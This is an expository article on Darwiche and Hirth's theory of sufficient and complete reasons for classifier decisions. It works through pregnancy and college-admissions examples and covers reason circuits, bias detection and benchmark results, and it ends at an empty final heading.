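# Complete reasons for classifier decisions, and how they support counterfactuals and the detection of bias

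## What is a logical reason for a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a procedure that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application. Engineers now usually build classifiers by fitting them to data. The result is often a large set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network or the probability tables of a Bayesian network, and nobody can tell from reading them why an applicant got a particular answer. Many tools try to explain such answers after the fact. LIME, for example, samples cases close to the one in question and fits a simpler model to them. Most of these tools are heuristic, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) points out that they don't guarantee the quality of their explanations.

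The logical approach represents a classifier as a formula. This is possible however the classifier was built, as long as its inputs and output each have finitely many possible values, because it then computes a definite function. A reason for a decision is a set of facts about the case that, together with the formula, imply the decision. Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a theory of such reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) introduced the theory, and *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) presented it at greater length.

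### From probabilities to a formula

Their opening example is a small medical classifier from Chan and Darwiche (2012), *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, a paper that dates from 2003. It classifies a patient as pregnant or not from a blood test (B), a urine test (U) and a scan (S), each positive or negative. It is a naive Bayes classifier, a probabilistic model that treats the pieces of evidence as independent once the true class is known. The probability of pregnancy before any test is .87, and the classifier answers yes if the probability given all three results is at least .9.

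The calculation is a sum. Take the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p itself. The starting point is then log(.87/.13), about 1.90, and each test result adds a fixed weight:

weight of a result = log (probability of the result if pregnant / probability of the result if not pregnant)

The urine test comes back negative for 27 percent of pregnant patients and positive for 10.7 percent of the others. A positive result therefore adds log(.73/.107), or 1.92, to the log-odds of pregnancy, and a negative one adds log(.27/.893), or −1.20. The probability threshold of .9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20.

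Three tests with two results each make only eight combinations, so one can work out all eight sums and write yes or no beside each. The yes answers turn out to be exactly those where the scan is positive or the other two tests both are:

S or (B and U)

This is a Boolean function, with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. It contains no probabilities, but it gives the same decision as the probabilistic model for every possible patient.

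The numbers can vary surprisingly widely without affecting the answers. Chan and Darwiche found that the lowest sum with a yes answer is 3.327 and the highest with a no is .619, so the threshold lies in a wide gap between them. The initial probability could be anything from .684 up to .970 without changing any answer. There are 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, and changing the initial probability alone can produce at most nine of them.

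Translating a probabilistic classifier into a Boolean function loses the probability behind each decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) tabulates an admissions model with four features and a threshold of .50. One successful applicant had a probability of .5642 and another had .9971. The Boolean function outputs yes for both, so a logical reason explains the decision but not how close it was to the threshold.

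Other kinds of model can also be translated into logical formulas. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf is already a conjunction of conditions, and a continuous quantity such as income appears only in comparisons with thresholds that the learning algorithm picked. For models with many inputs, listing every combination of input values is infeasible, so researchers use compilation algorithms that derive the formula without doing so.

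### Implicants and sufficient reasons

A feature is an input variable of the classifier, such as the urine test. An instance assigns a value to every feature, such as one patient's three results. The decision is the classifier's output on that instance. A characteristic is a feature together with its value in the instance, such as "the scan was positive".

An implicant of a formula is a set of characteristics that makes the formula true whatever values the other features take. "Scan positive and blood test positive" is an implicant of the pregnancy formula, although the positive scan alone is enough. A prime implicant is an implicant that needs all its characteristics to guarantee that the formula is true. The pregnancy formula has two prime implicants, S alone and B with U.

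Prime implicants belong to the classifier as a whole. To explain a single decision, one keeps only those that are true of the instance at hand. A sufficient reason for a decision is thus a set of characteristics that meets three conditions:

1. The instance has all of them.
2. Every other instance that has all of them gets the same decision.
3. No smaller set drawn from them satisfies the second condition.

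*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) gives the example of a patient, Susan, whose scan, blood test and urine test are all positive. The classifier's decision about her has two sufficient reasons, the positive scan alone and the positive blood and urine tests together. If her urine test had been negative, the scan would be the only sufficient reason.

The reasons for a negative decision are found the same way, but from the negation of the formula, which here is "not S, and either not B or not U". A patient with a negative scan, a negative blood test and a positive urine test receives a negative decision, and the sufficient reason is the two negative results.

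"Minimal" means that nothing can go. It does not mean shortest, and the pair of tests is as good a sufficient reason for Susan's result as the scan. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the full instance trivially guarantees its own decision, and one can strip characteristics from it until no more will come off. (If the classifier gives the same answer to everybody, they all come off, and the reason is the empty set.)

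A single decision can have many sufficient reasons, and they can be long. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest each involved nine votes. A reason of that size is exact, but a person probably wouldn't find it enlightening.

### Where the idea came from

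W. V. Quine and Edward McCluskey studied prime implicants in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1992) later used them in fault diagnosis to define a "kernel diagnosis". This is a minimal statement about which of some of a device's components are healthy or faulty that remains consistent with the device's behavior whatever the state of the other components. It closely resembles a sufficient reason, which fixes a few features and lets the rest vary freely.

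Shih and colleagues introduced the notion to classifiers under the name "PI-explanation" (PI stands for prime implicant). Ignatiev and colleagues reached it through abduction, which infers hypotheses that would entail an observation. They treat the decision as the observation, the characteristics of the instance as the hypotheses and the classifier as background theory. An "abductive explanation" is then a minimal set of hypotheses that entails the decision, and they showed that it is a prime implicant lying within the instance. Their method, which they tried on neural networks, needs only an encoding of the model as constraints and a solver that can check whether the constraints entail a given output.

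Darwiche and Hirth preferred the name "sufficient reason" because they wanted to distinguish the concept from other sorts of reason. Felix Lindner and Katrin Möllney had also used this name in 2019, in work on moral judgments. All three names mean the same thing.

An anchor differs from a sufficient reason, although the two sound similar. An anchor is a set of characteristics that makes the same label highly likely under some distribution over the remaining features. A sufficient reason guarantees the same label whatever values the remaining features take, so it doesn't depend on a distribution.

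### An admissions classifier

To show the theory at work, Darwiche and Hirth made up a classifier for college admissions with five yes-or-no features:

- E: passed the entrance exam
- F: is a first-time applicant
- G: has good grades
- W: has work experience
- R: comes from a rich hometown

An applicant gets in exactly when this formula is true:

[E and ((F and (G or W)) or (not F and R))] or (G and R and W)

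Applicants who passed the exam get in on a first application if they have good grades or work experience, and on a later one if they come from a rich hometown. Under the last bracket, anyone with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown also gets in, which is the only route for applicants who failed the exam. Of the 32 possible applicants, 12 get in.

The feature R is protected, meaning that it should not influence the decision. Darwiche and Hirth give gender, zip code and ethnicity as other examples of protected features. R's protected status comes from people's judgment about what an admissions office may consider, not from the formula, and they may make that judgment only after the classifier is designed.

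With letters side by side for "and", the formula has six prime implicants:

EFW, EFG, GRW, E(not F)R, ERW, EGR

It is worth checking one by hand. Take EFW, a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has work experience. Since W is true, "G or W" is true; since F is true as well, the inner bracket is true; and with E the whole first part is true. Grades and hometown never entered the argument, so EFW is an implicant. It is also prime, because each of its three characteristics is indispensable:

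- Without E, an applicant with F and W but no exam pass and poor grades fails both parts of the formula.
- Without F, an applicant with E and W who has applied before and has no rich hometown is out.
- Without W, a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither good grades nor work experience is out.

EGR is less obvious, since those three letters never appear together in the formula. It is a guarantee because, alongside the exam, good grades are enough if the applicant is applying for the first time, and a rich hometown is enough if not. The same reasoning applies to ERW. The other four items on the list would describe the classifier completely without these two, so methods for simplifying formulas may discard EGR and ERW. An explanation has to keep them, because each is a guarantee that some applicants have.

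The list also contains both F and "not F", because being a first-time applicant can help or hurt. For example, someone with an exam pass and a rich hometown but poor grades and no work experience is admitted on a second application but not on a first.

Three of the twelve successful applicants have names:

| Applicant | E | F | G | W | R | Sufficient reasons for admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
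| Scott | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | E(not F)R, EGR, ERW, GRW |
| Robin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | EFG, EFW, EGR, ERW, GRW |
| April | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | EFG, EFW |

For each applicant, the last column contains the items from the list of six that are true of that applicant. The items left out are only E(not F)R for Robin, the two with F for Scott, and all those with R for April.

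Rejections have reasons of the same kind. The classifier rejects anyone who has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown, whatever their exam result, grades or work experience. Neither condition is enough on its own, since Scott was admitted despite having applied before, and April was admitted despite not coming from a rich hometown.

Robin's five sufficient reasons create a practical difficulty, because the one a procedure finds can depend on the order in which it checks the characteristics. Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding one sufficient reason. It starts with the whole instance, goes through the characteristics in turn, and drops each one if those remaining still guarantee the decision. If it checks Robin's exam pass first, it can drop it, since the other four characteristics include GRW. It can then drop first-time status, but it must keep grades,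 work experience and hometown, so it ends with GRW. In the opposite order, it drops the hometown and then the work experience, and ends with EFG.

So the reason found for the same decision on the same applicant may or may not include the protected feature, depending only on the order of the checks. An auditor who saw only GRW might think Robin was admitted because of a rich hometown, although April, who differs from Robin only in hometown, was also admitted. If the auditor saw only EFG, they might think hometown plays no part in this classifier, but all four of Scott's reasons contain R. Darwiche and Hirth therefore join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the result the complete reason.

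## What does the complete reason for a decision contain?

Scott has applied before, and his value for each of the other four features is yes. Joining his four sufficient reasons with "or" gives the complete reason for his admission:

EGR or ERW or E(not F)R or GRW

An equivalent way to write it is as a series of conditions that must all hold:

R and (E or G) and (E or W) and (not F or G or W)

The two forms agree. The second and third conditions together hold exactly when E is true or when G and W both are. If E is true, the last bracket still requires "not F", G or W, which gives E(not F), EG and EW. If G and W are both true, the last bracket already holds, which gives GW. Adding R to each of these gives the four sufficient reasons. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) prints the formula in the second form, for an applicant named Luna who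 has Scott's characteristics.

The first form is easier to read as a list of reasons, but the second can be far shorter. Suppose a licensing office requires one of two documents in each of twenty categories, and an applicant hands in all forty. Any choice of one document per category is a sufficient reason for granting the license, so the first form lists 2^20, or 1,048,576, reasons. The second form has twenty brackets with two documents in each.

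Each decision has only one complete reason, up to logical equivalence. Two formulas that are true of exactly the same instances count as the same complete reason, even if they are written differently.

### Recovering the sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth's central theorem is that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons for the decision. Rewriting the formula therefore doesn't lose any of the original reasons or add new ones.

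This doesn't hold for disjunctions in general. For example, "EFG or E(not F)R" joins two prime implicants of the admissions formula. EGR is also a prime implicant of both the formula and this disjunction, but the disjunction doesn't list it. A rule called consensus produces EGR by merging a set that contains a characteristic with a set that contains its negation, and dropping both the characteristic and its negation. A disjunction lists all its prime implicants if consensus can add nothing new to it and no set in it contains another.

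The sufficient reasons for a decision all come from one instance, so no feature can appear plain in one reason and negated in another. Scott, for example, can't be both a first-time applicant and a repeat one, so the consensus rule doesn't apply to any pair of his reasons.

There is also a direct proof. For any implicant of Scott's complete reason, there is a possible applicant who has all the characteristics in it but is Scott's opposite in every other feature. This applicant satisfies the complete reason, and so has every characteristic in at least one of Scott's sufficient reasons. The applicant shares nothing with Scott outside the implicant, so the implicant must contain that whole sufficient reason. If the implicant is prime, it has no unnecessary characteristics, so it must be that sufficient reason. Conversely, each sufficient reason is an implicant of the complete reason. It is also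 prime, since any smaller implicant would contain a smaller sufficient reason, and sufficient reasons are minimal.

The theorem lets researchers work with the complete reason instead of the classifier. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) does this for random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees vote on the answer. The method first constructs the complete reason, which takes linear time once the classifier is in a suitable form, and then extracts every sufficient reason from it.

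### The weakest condition that Scott's characteristics allow

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) derives the complete reason differently. An explanation of Scott's admission should be a condition that is true of Scott and guarantees admission. It should also be as weak as possible, meaning true of as many applicants as possible, so that it leaves out whatever doesn't matter. These requirements alone would make the admissions formula itself the explanation for all twelve successful applicants, because it is the weakest condition that guarantees admission. Darwiche therefore also requires that the condition use only Scott's own characteristics, combined with "and" and "or". The weakest condition of this kind is the complete reason.

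This is because any formula of this kind that guarantees admission expands into a disjunction of sets of Scott's characteristics. Each set must guarantee admission by itself, so each contains one of the four sufficient reasons. Anyone who satisfies the formula therefore also satisfies the complete reason, so the formula can't be weaker.

Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, turn this definition into a shortcut. They write the admissions formula as brackets joined by "and":

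(E or G) and (E or R) and (E or W) and (F or R) and (not F or G or W)

The next step is to delete everything that is not true of Scott. This removes only the plain F, so (F or R) becomes R. That makes (E or R) redundant, and the remaining formula is Scott's complete reason. The deletion works because a set of characteristics guarantees the formula only if it includes at least one from every bracket, and no set of Scott's characteristics can include F.

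The definition also extends to groups of applicants. For example, the classifier rejects everyone who failed the exam, has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown, whatever their grades and work experience. The complete reason for this collective decision is "not R, and either not E or not F". Grades and work experience can't appear in the reason because they vary within the group.

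The restriction to the instance's own characteristics is easy to break by accident. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, work through a small example with three features. Renamed X, Y and Z, its formula is

(X or not Y) and (not X or not Y or Z)

The paper gives the instance as X, not Y, not Z, and its sufficient reasons as "not Y" and XZ. But XZ can't be a reason for an instance that lacks Z. The reasons fit the instance X, not Y, Z, which is evidently the intended one. For the instance as printed, deletion leaves "not Y" as the complete reason.

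Darwiche and Hirth describe the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision. The sufficient part is plain, since everyone who satisfies Scott's complete reason gets in. The word "necessary" is easier to misread. April gets in without satisfying Scott's complete reason, so the condition is not necessary for admission. It is necessary for explaining Scott's admission, in the sense that any weaker or stronger condition would explain it less well:

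- Adding EFG as a fifth alternative would weaken the condition. It would still guarantee admission, but it would include a route that was never open to Scott, who is not a first-time applicant.
- Removing GRW would strengthen the condition. It would still guarantee admission, but it would hide the fact that Scott would have got in even if he had failed the exam.

No single set of characteristics could do this for Scott, because the only characteristic that all four reasons share is the rich hometown, which doesn't guarantee the decision by itself.

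### Congruent decisions

Nine of the twelve successful applicants satisfy Scott's complete reason, and they are the nine who come from rich hometowns. The other three are April and two applicants who are like her except that one lacks good grades and the other lacks work experience.

Darwiche and Ji call two instances congruent if the characteristics they share guarantee the decision. They prove that an instance satisfies the complete reason for the decision on another exactly when the two are congruent. An applicant who satisfies Scott's complete reason has all the characteristics in one of his sufficient reasons, so the characteristics they share guarantee the decision. Conversely, if their shared characteristics guarantee the decision, then some minimal subset of those characteristics also guarantees it, and that subset is a sufficient reason for both.

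April and Scott both passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. These three are not enough for admission, because the classifier rejects an applicant who has them but has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown. April avoids that rejection by being a first-time applicant, and Scott avoids it by coming from a rich hometown. In this sense the classifier admitted them for different reasons, and neither of April's sufficient reasons, EFG and EFW, is true of Scott.

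The same method gives the complete reasons for all three named applicants:

| Applicant | Complete reason for admission | Successful applicants who satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | R and (E or G) and (E or W) and (not F or G or W) | 9 of 12 |
| Robin | [E and (F or R) and (G or W)] or (G and R and W) | 11 of 12 |
| April | E and F and (G or W) | 6 of 12 |

The only successful applicant who is not congruent with Robin passed the exam (E), comes from a rich hometown (R), has applied before, and has neither good grades nor work experience. This applicant shares only E and R with Robin, and those two characteristics are not enough to admit a first-time applicant without good grades or work experience.

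Congruence is symmetric but not transitive. Robin is congruent with both Scott and April, but Scott and April are not congruent with each other. So the successful applicants can't be sorted into separate groups, each admitted for its own reason. Congruent applicants can also have different complete reasons. Scott and Robin share three sufficient reasons, but Robin has two that Scott lacks, and Scott has one that Robin lacks.

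### What a single sufficient reason leaves out

Suppose the admissions office gave Scott only GRW. He would learn that his grades, work experience and hometown were enough to admit him, regardless of the exam and his earlier application. He wouldn't learn that he would have been admitted even without good grades, or that his exam pass is part of three other reasons. He would also get a poor idea of who else was admitted on the same grounds, because only four applicants, counting Scott, have all of G, R and W, while nine satisfy his complete reason.

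*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with a loan classifier. It approves anyone over 20 who wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old with a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank applies for an education loan. There are three sufficient reasons for approval: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the lender reports only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any part. They might also think the loan depended on its purpose, when they would have got it for any purpose.

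Biradar and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of reporting every reason because the full list can be too large to understand. The complete reason only partly solves this problem. It can be much more compact than the list, as with the twenty categories of documents, but a compact formula with many nested conditions may still be hard for the person who receives it to understand.

They themselves propose condensing the sufficient reasons into a score for each feature. The Holler-Packel index counts the reasons that contain the feature. For Scott, it gives 4 to the hometown, 3 to the exam, 2 each to grades and work experience, and 1 to the earlier application. The Deegan-Packel index also counts these reasons but gives less weight to longer ones. A reason with two characteristics adds 1/2 to the score of each, and a reason with three adds 1/3. The Responsibility index uses only the shortest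 reason that contains the feature. All of Scott's reasons have three characteristics, so every feature scores 1/3.

The choice of measure matters in the loan example too. Biradar and colleagues suggest that the credit score is arguably more relevant than age, because it is enough by itself. The Deegan-Packel and Responsibility indices reflect this by giving the credit score 1 and age 1/2, but the Holler-Packel index gives each of them 1.

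Scores are easier to understand than a formula, but you can't tell from them which characteristics work together. For example, one decision might have the sufficient reasons AB and CD, and another might have AC and BD. All three measures give the same scores to A, B, C and D in both cases, even though A and B together guarantee the first decision but not the second.

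## How is the complete reason computed, and what does it cost?

Darwiche and Hirth's algorithm builds the complete reason directly from the classifier. Finding every sufficient reason and joining them all with "or" would give the same result, but it is a poor method because there may be a million of them. The individual sufficient reasons can be extracted from the complete reason later if needed.

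The difficulty of computing the complete reason depends heavily on the form of the classifier's formula. With an arbitrary formula, finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard, as de Colnet and Marquis (2023) point out in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known.) If a formula is true of every instance, its only sufficient reason is the empty set, so a fast method for finding reasons would also recognize such formulas quickly, which is itself a hard problem. The algorithm therefore starts from a form that makes such problems easy.

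### Decision diagrams and circuits

A decision diagram is a flowchart of tests on features. One starts at the first test, follows the branch that matches the instance, and continues until a branch ends in a decision. Several branches may lead to the same test, which can make a diagram much smaller than a tree. If all paths test the features in the same order, and none of them twice, the diagram is an ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD. The admissions classifier has one with seven tests:

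| Test | Feature | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E (passed the exam) | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2 | F (first-time applicant) | go to 4 | go to 5 |
| 3 | R (rich hometown) | go to 6 | reject |
| 4 | G (good grades) | admit | go to 7 |
| 5 | R (rich hometown) | admit | reject |
| 6 | G (good grades) | go to 7 | reject |
| 7 | W (work experience) | admit | reject |

Scott, who passed the exam, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown, goes through tests 1, 2 and 5 and gets in.

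To turn a diagram into a formula, one replaces each test of a feature X by

(X and A) or (not X and B)

where A is the formula for the "yes" branch and B the formula for the "no" branch. The result is a circuit of and-gates and or-gates. A Decision-DNNF circuit is slightly more general (DNNF stands for "decomposable negation normal form"). It may also contain and-gates that join separate parts, as long as the parts have no features in common. The licensing office that wants one of two documents in each of twenty categories fits this form well, with twenty tiny diagrams under one and-gate. Programs such as C2D and D4 compile ordinary formulas into Decision-DNNF circuits. Getting there from a learned model is a separate problem, and for large models it is the harder one.

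### Consensus, then filtering

The algorithm has two steps:

1. Consensus: to every "(X and A) or (not X and B)" in the circuit, add the third alternative "A and B".
2. Filtering: replace every characteristic that the instance does not have by 0, meaning false.

The first step doesn't change which instances satisfy the circuit. If A and B are both true, one of the original alternatives is true as well, whatever the value of X. The addition matters only after the second step. For an instance that has X, filtering removes the alternative with "not X" and leaves

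(X and A) or (A and B)

A set of the instance's characteristics can guarantee a positive result at this test in these two ways. If the set includes X, it only needs to guarantee A. If it doesn't include X, it must guarantee both A and B, because the test could have either outcome. This reasoning requires that neither A nor B contains X, which is always true in a Decision-DNNF.

Darwiche and Hirth call the result a reason circuit and prove that it is equivalent to the complete reason. Each step takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many sufficient reasons there are. For a negative decision, the algorithm starts from a circuit for the negation of the classifier.

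A small example shows why the consensus step is necessary. Take the classifier

(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)

and an instance that has X, Y and Z. The circuit tests Z, with X on the "yes" branch and Y on the "no" branch. Filtering alone replaces "not Z" by 0 and leaves only XZ. But XY is also a sufficient reason, because an instance with both X and Y gets a positive decision whatever Z is. The consensus step adds "X and Y", which survives the filter, and the result is "XZ or XY".

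Darwiche and Hirth use the same formula to criticize an earlier algorithm by Shih, Choi and Darwiche that lists sufficient reasons. That algorithm worked from a set of prime implicants just large enough to describe the classifier. XZ and "Y and not Z" are enough to describe the classifier here, so the algorithm might never produce XY.

Losing a reason in this way can make an unbiased decision look biased. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. Suppose Z is protected. Someone who has only the reason XZ would conclude that the decision is biased. But the missing reason, XY, contains no protected feature, and changing Z doesn't change the decision, because Y then guarantees it.

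On the admissions diagram, one can apply both steps by hand, from the last test back to the first. It helps to write the two surviving alternatives as "A and (X or B)", which is equivalent. For an instance with "not X", the corresponding formula is "B and (not X or A)". Scott's results are:

| Test | Scott's characteristic | Formula after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | W | W |
| 6 | G | G and W |
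| 5 | R | R |
| 4 | G | G or W |
| 3 | R | R and G and W |
| 2 | not F | R and (not F or G or W) |
| 1 | E | R and (not F or G or W) and [E or (R and G and W)] |

The last row is Scott's complete reason. It is equivalent to the version with four brackets because R must hold, which reduces the part in square brackets to "(E or G) and (E or W)".

### Why reason circuits are easy to query

After filtering, the circuit contains only the instance's own characteristics. Scott's circuit contains "not F" but never F, and the other four features appear only unnegated. A circuit in which no feature appears both negated and unnegated is monotone, which means that making one more of its characteristics true can turn the output from false to true but never from true to false.

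In a monotone circuit, if A and B can each be true, they can also be true together. This removes the main obstacle to reasoning about formulas, which is that A may require X while B requires "not X". To find out whether the circuit can ever be true, one sets every characteristic to 1 and computes the output. To find out whether it is always true, one sets them all to 0 instead. Each check takes a single pass through the circuit.

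Many questions about the sufficient reasons can be answered with passes of this kind. Setting R to 0 and everything else to 1 tests whether the rich hometown appears in every reason for Scott's admission. The output is 0, so it does. The same test for E outputs 1, so at least one reason, GRW, doesn't include the exam. Checking all the features this way takes one pass per feature. Testing whether the decision is biased takes a single pass, with the protected characteristics set to 0 and the others to 1. An output of 0 means that every sufficient reason includes at least one protected feature.

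All of this can be done without listing the reasons. The licensing office's decision has about a million sufficient reasons, but its reason circuit has only about as many gates as there are documents, so a computer can go through it almost instantly.

Darwiche and Hirth can also extract the list of reasons from the circuit by working upwards in the same way. At each test, the algorithm combines every reason for one branch with every reason for the other. It then adds the instance's characteristic to each reason for the branch that the instance takes, and discards any set that contains a smaller one. At test 2, Scott's branch has the reason R and the other branch has G and W. The combinations are GR and RW, and adding "not F" to R gives (not F)R. At test 1, those three reasons belong to Scott's branch, and the other branch has only GRW. Every combination contains GRW, so only GRW is kept.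 Adding E to the three reasons gives EGR, ERW and E(not F)R, which completes Scott's four reasons.

### Quantifying characteristics

A year later, Darwiche and Marquis showed that consensus and filtering together carry out a single logical operation, which they named universal literal quantification. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as F or "not F". To quantify a literal ℓ from a formula φ, one forms

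∀ℓ · φ = (ℓ or φ|¬ℓ) and φ|ℓ

Here φ|ℓ is φ with ℓ set to true, and φ|¬ℓ is φ with ℓ set to false. An instance that has ℓ satisfies the new formula whenever it satisfies φ. An instance that lacks ℓ must satisfy both φ|ℓ and φ|¬ℓ, which means that its decision is positive and would remain positive if ℓ became true.

Quantifying "not F" from the admissions formula shows the effect. For a repeat applicant, the formula reduces to "(E and R) or (G and R and W)". For a first-time applicant, it reduces to "[E and (G or W)] or (G and R and W)". The quantified formula is

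[not F or (E and (G or W)) or (G and R and W)] and [(E and R) or (G and R and W)]

The computation removes three of the twelve successful applicants, April and the two who resemble her. All three are first-time applicants who would be rejected on a second application. Only the remaining nine satisfy Scott's complete reason.

Quantifying all the instance's characteristics, in any order, gives the complete reason for a decision. In Scott's case, quantifying the other four changes nothing further. In general, an instance remains after all the quantifications only if its decision stays the same when any of the characteristics in which it differs from the original instance are switched, singly or together.

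This definition clarifies which kinds of formula permit a fast computation. Quantification always passes through an "and", meaning that one can quantify each side separately. It passes through an "or" if the two sides have no features in common. In "(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)", both sides contain Z. Quantifying Z on each side separately gives XZ and nothing else, which is the same mistake as filtering without consensus. The remedy is to rewrite the formula first:

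(Z or Y) and (not Z or X)

This is equivalent, and neither "or" now has the same feature on both sides. Replacing "not Z" by 0 leaves "(Z or Y) and X", which is "XZ or XY". Every test in a Decision-DNNF can be rewritten this way, and the result is always equivalent to the 2020 algorithm's.

The same rule applies to any formula in which the two sides of an "or" never share a feature. Darwiche calls such formulas or-decomposable. The most basic example is a formula made of brackets joined by "and", with simple alternatives inside each bracket. Quantifying literals from such a formula is the deletion shortcut that turned the admissions formula into Scott's complete reason. Another example is the sentential decision diagram (SDD), which branches on whole formulas instead of single features. An SDD can be exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD for the same classifier, and Darwiche and Marquis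 show how to quantify literals from an SDD in linear time.

### A closed form for trees and graphs

For decision trees, and for decision graphs in which branches may rejoin, Darwiche and Ji wrote down the complete reason directly. Their rule assigns a formula to each point in the graph:

- An endpoint with the instance's label gets "true", and an endpoint with any other label gets "false".
- A test gets one bracket for each branch, joined by "and". For the branch that the instance follows, the bracket contains that branch's formula. For every other branch, it contains that branch's formula or the instance's own value for the tested feature.

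For a yes-or-no feature, this is again "A and (X or B)", but the rule adds a simple way to read the answer off a tree. A set of characteristics guarantees the decision if it blocks every path to a different label. So for each such path, we list the instance's characteristics that conflict with it, joined by "or" in a bracket, and then join the brackets with "and".

April's value is yes for every feature except the rich hometown. The admissions diagram has five paths to rejection:

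| Path to rejection | April's characteristics that block it |
|---|---|
| E, F, not G, not W | G or W |
| E, not F, not R | F |
| not E, not R | E |
| not E, R, not G | E or not R or G |
| not E, R, G, not W | E or not R or W |

The third bracket requires E, which makes the last two redundant. What remains is "E and F and (G or W)", April's complete reason.

The redundant brackets contain "not R", although neither of April's two sufficient reasons involves her hometown. A reason circuit can thus contain a protected feature that appears in none of the sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth point this out about their own circuit for April, whose admission is unbiased. Searching the circuit for protected features therefore cannot replace the test with zeros and ones.

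A decision tree's complete reason needs at most one bracket for each endpoint whose label differs from the decision, so it can't be much larger than the tree. A decision graph may have far more paths than tests, because branches rejoin. If we keep the graph's formula nested, we can reuse the part for each shared test, and the formula's size stays proportional to the graph's.

Darwiche and Ji also allow more than two labels and features with more than two values, including numbers. One of their examples is a tree learned from the iris data, a standard collection of flower measurements. It compares petal width with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, and petal length with 4.9. These thresholds divide widths into four intervals and lengths into two, and the tree can't distinguish flowers that fall into the same intervals. It classifies a flower with width 0.8 and length 5.3 as *Iris virginica*. Three paths lead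 to other species:

- a width of at most 0.6
- a width above 0.6 and up to 1.7, with a length of at most 4.9
- a width above 1.5 and up to 1.7, with a length above 4.9

Only the flower's width blocks the first and third paths, and only its length blocks the second. The complete reason is therefore that the width is between 0.6 and 1.5 and the length is above 4.9. A complete reason can't combine neighboring intervals into a wider range, so general reasons were later designed to do this.

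### Positive and negative decisions

A decision graph works equally well for explaining admissions and rejections. To explain a rejection, one blocks the paths to admission instead. SDDs are almost as convenient, because negating one takes linear time.

Decision-DNNF circuits don't have this advantage. Their and-gates can join separate parts, and negating such a gate produces an "or" that is not a test of a feature. There is no known efficient way to negate these circuits in general, so an auditor who wants to explain both admissions and rejections needs one circuit for the classifier and another for its negation. The second may be much harder to obtain than the first.

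Formulas made of brackets have the same weakness, as in the licensing office example. The rule for granting a license needs only twenty brackets, but the rule for refusing one needs 1,048,576. A license is refused when both documents are missing in at least one category, and writing this as brackets joined by "and" takes one bracket for every way of choosing one document per category. Explaining a refusal from that formula would take far too much computation, although a decision diagram with forty tests handles both decisions.

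### How many reasons there are in practice

In 2022, Darwiche and Ji measured how much computation it takes to list reasons. They used ten decision trees learned from public data sets and five decision graphs that Shih, Choi and Darwiche had compiled from Bayesian networks. They explained decisions on up to 1,000 cases per tree, none of them used in training, and on 1,000 random instances per graph, for a total of 13,963 decisions. They compared a method that lists all the sufficient reasons with one that finds only the shortest, and gave each method at most 60 seconds per decision.

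Six of the benchmarks show the range of results. Adult contains census records used to predict income, and COMPAS contains criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending. Isolet contains recordings of spoken letters, Gisette handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes. The last row is one of the compiled graphs.

| Benchmark | Nodes in the tree or graph | Average number of sufficient reasons | Time-outs when listing all | Time-outs when finding the shortest |
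|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 726 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 55 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolet | 645 | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gisette | 231 | 3,288.4 | 486 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,681 | 1,851.6 | 657 | 8 |
| math-skills | 3,693,629 | 9.6 | 26 | 0 |

Over all fifteen benchmarks, listing every reason timed out on 2,222 decisions, about one in six, and finding the shortest timed out on 37. The averages cover only the decisions on which both methods finished, which for Fashion-MNIST is at most 343 of the 1,000. The decisions that timed out probably have more reasons than the ones that didn't, so the true average for Fashion-MNIST is likely to be well above 1,850.

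The size of a classifier is a poor predictor of the number of reasons. The Gisette tree has less than a third as many nodes as the Adult tree, but over a thousand times as many reasons per decision. The number of features is also a poor predictor, since the Isolet tree uses 201 features and the Gisette tree only 111. The lists of reasons are short enough to read for the income and criminal-record data sets, where bias is an obvious concern.

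Darwiche and Ji did not report the time for constructing the complete reason itself, since the closed form gives it in linear time. The running times they reported come from a Python program on the hardware of the time, so a newer machine would have fewer time-outs, though it would still have to list just as many reasons.

### What remains hard

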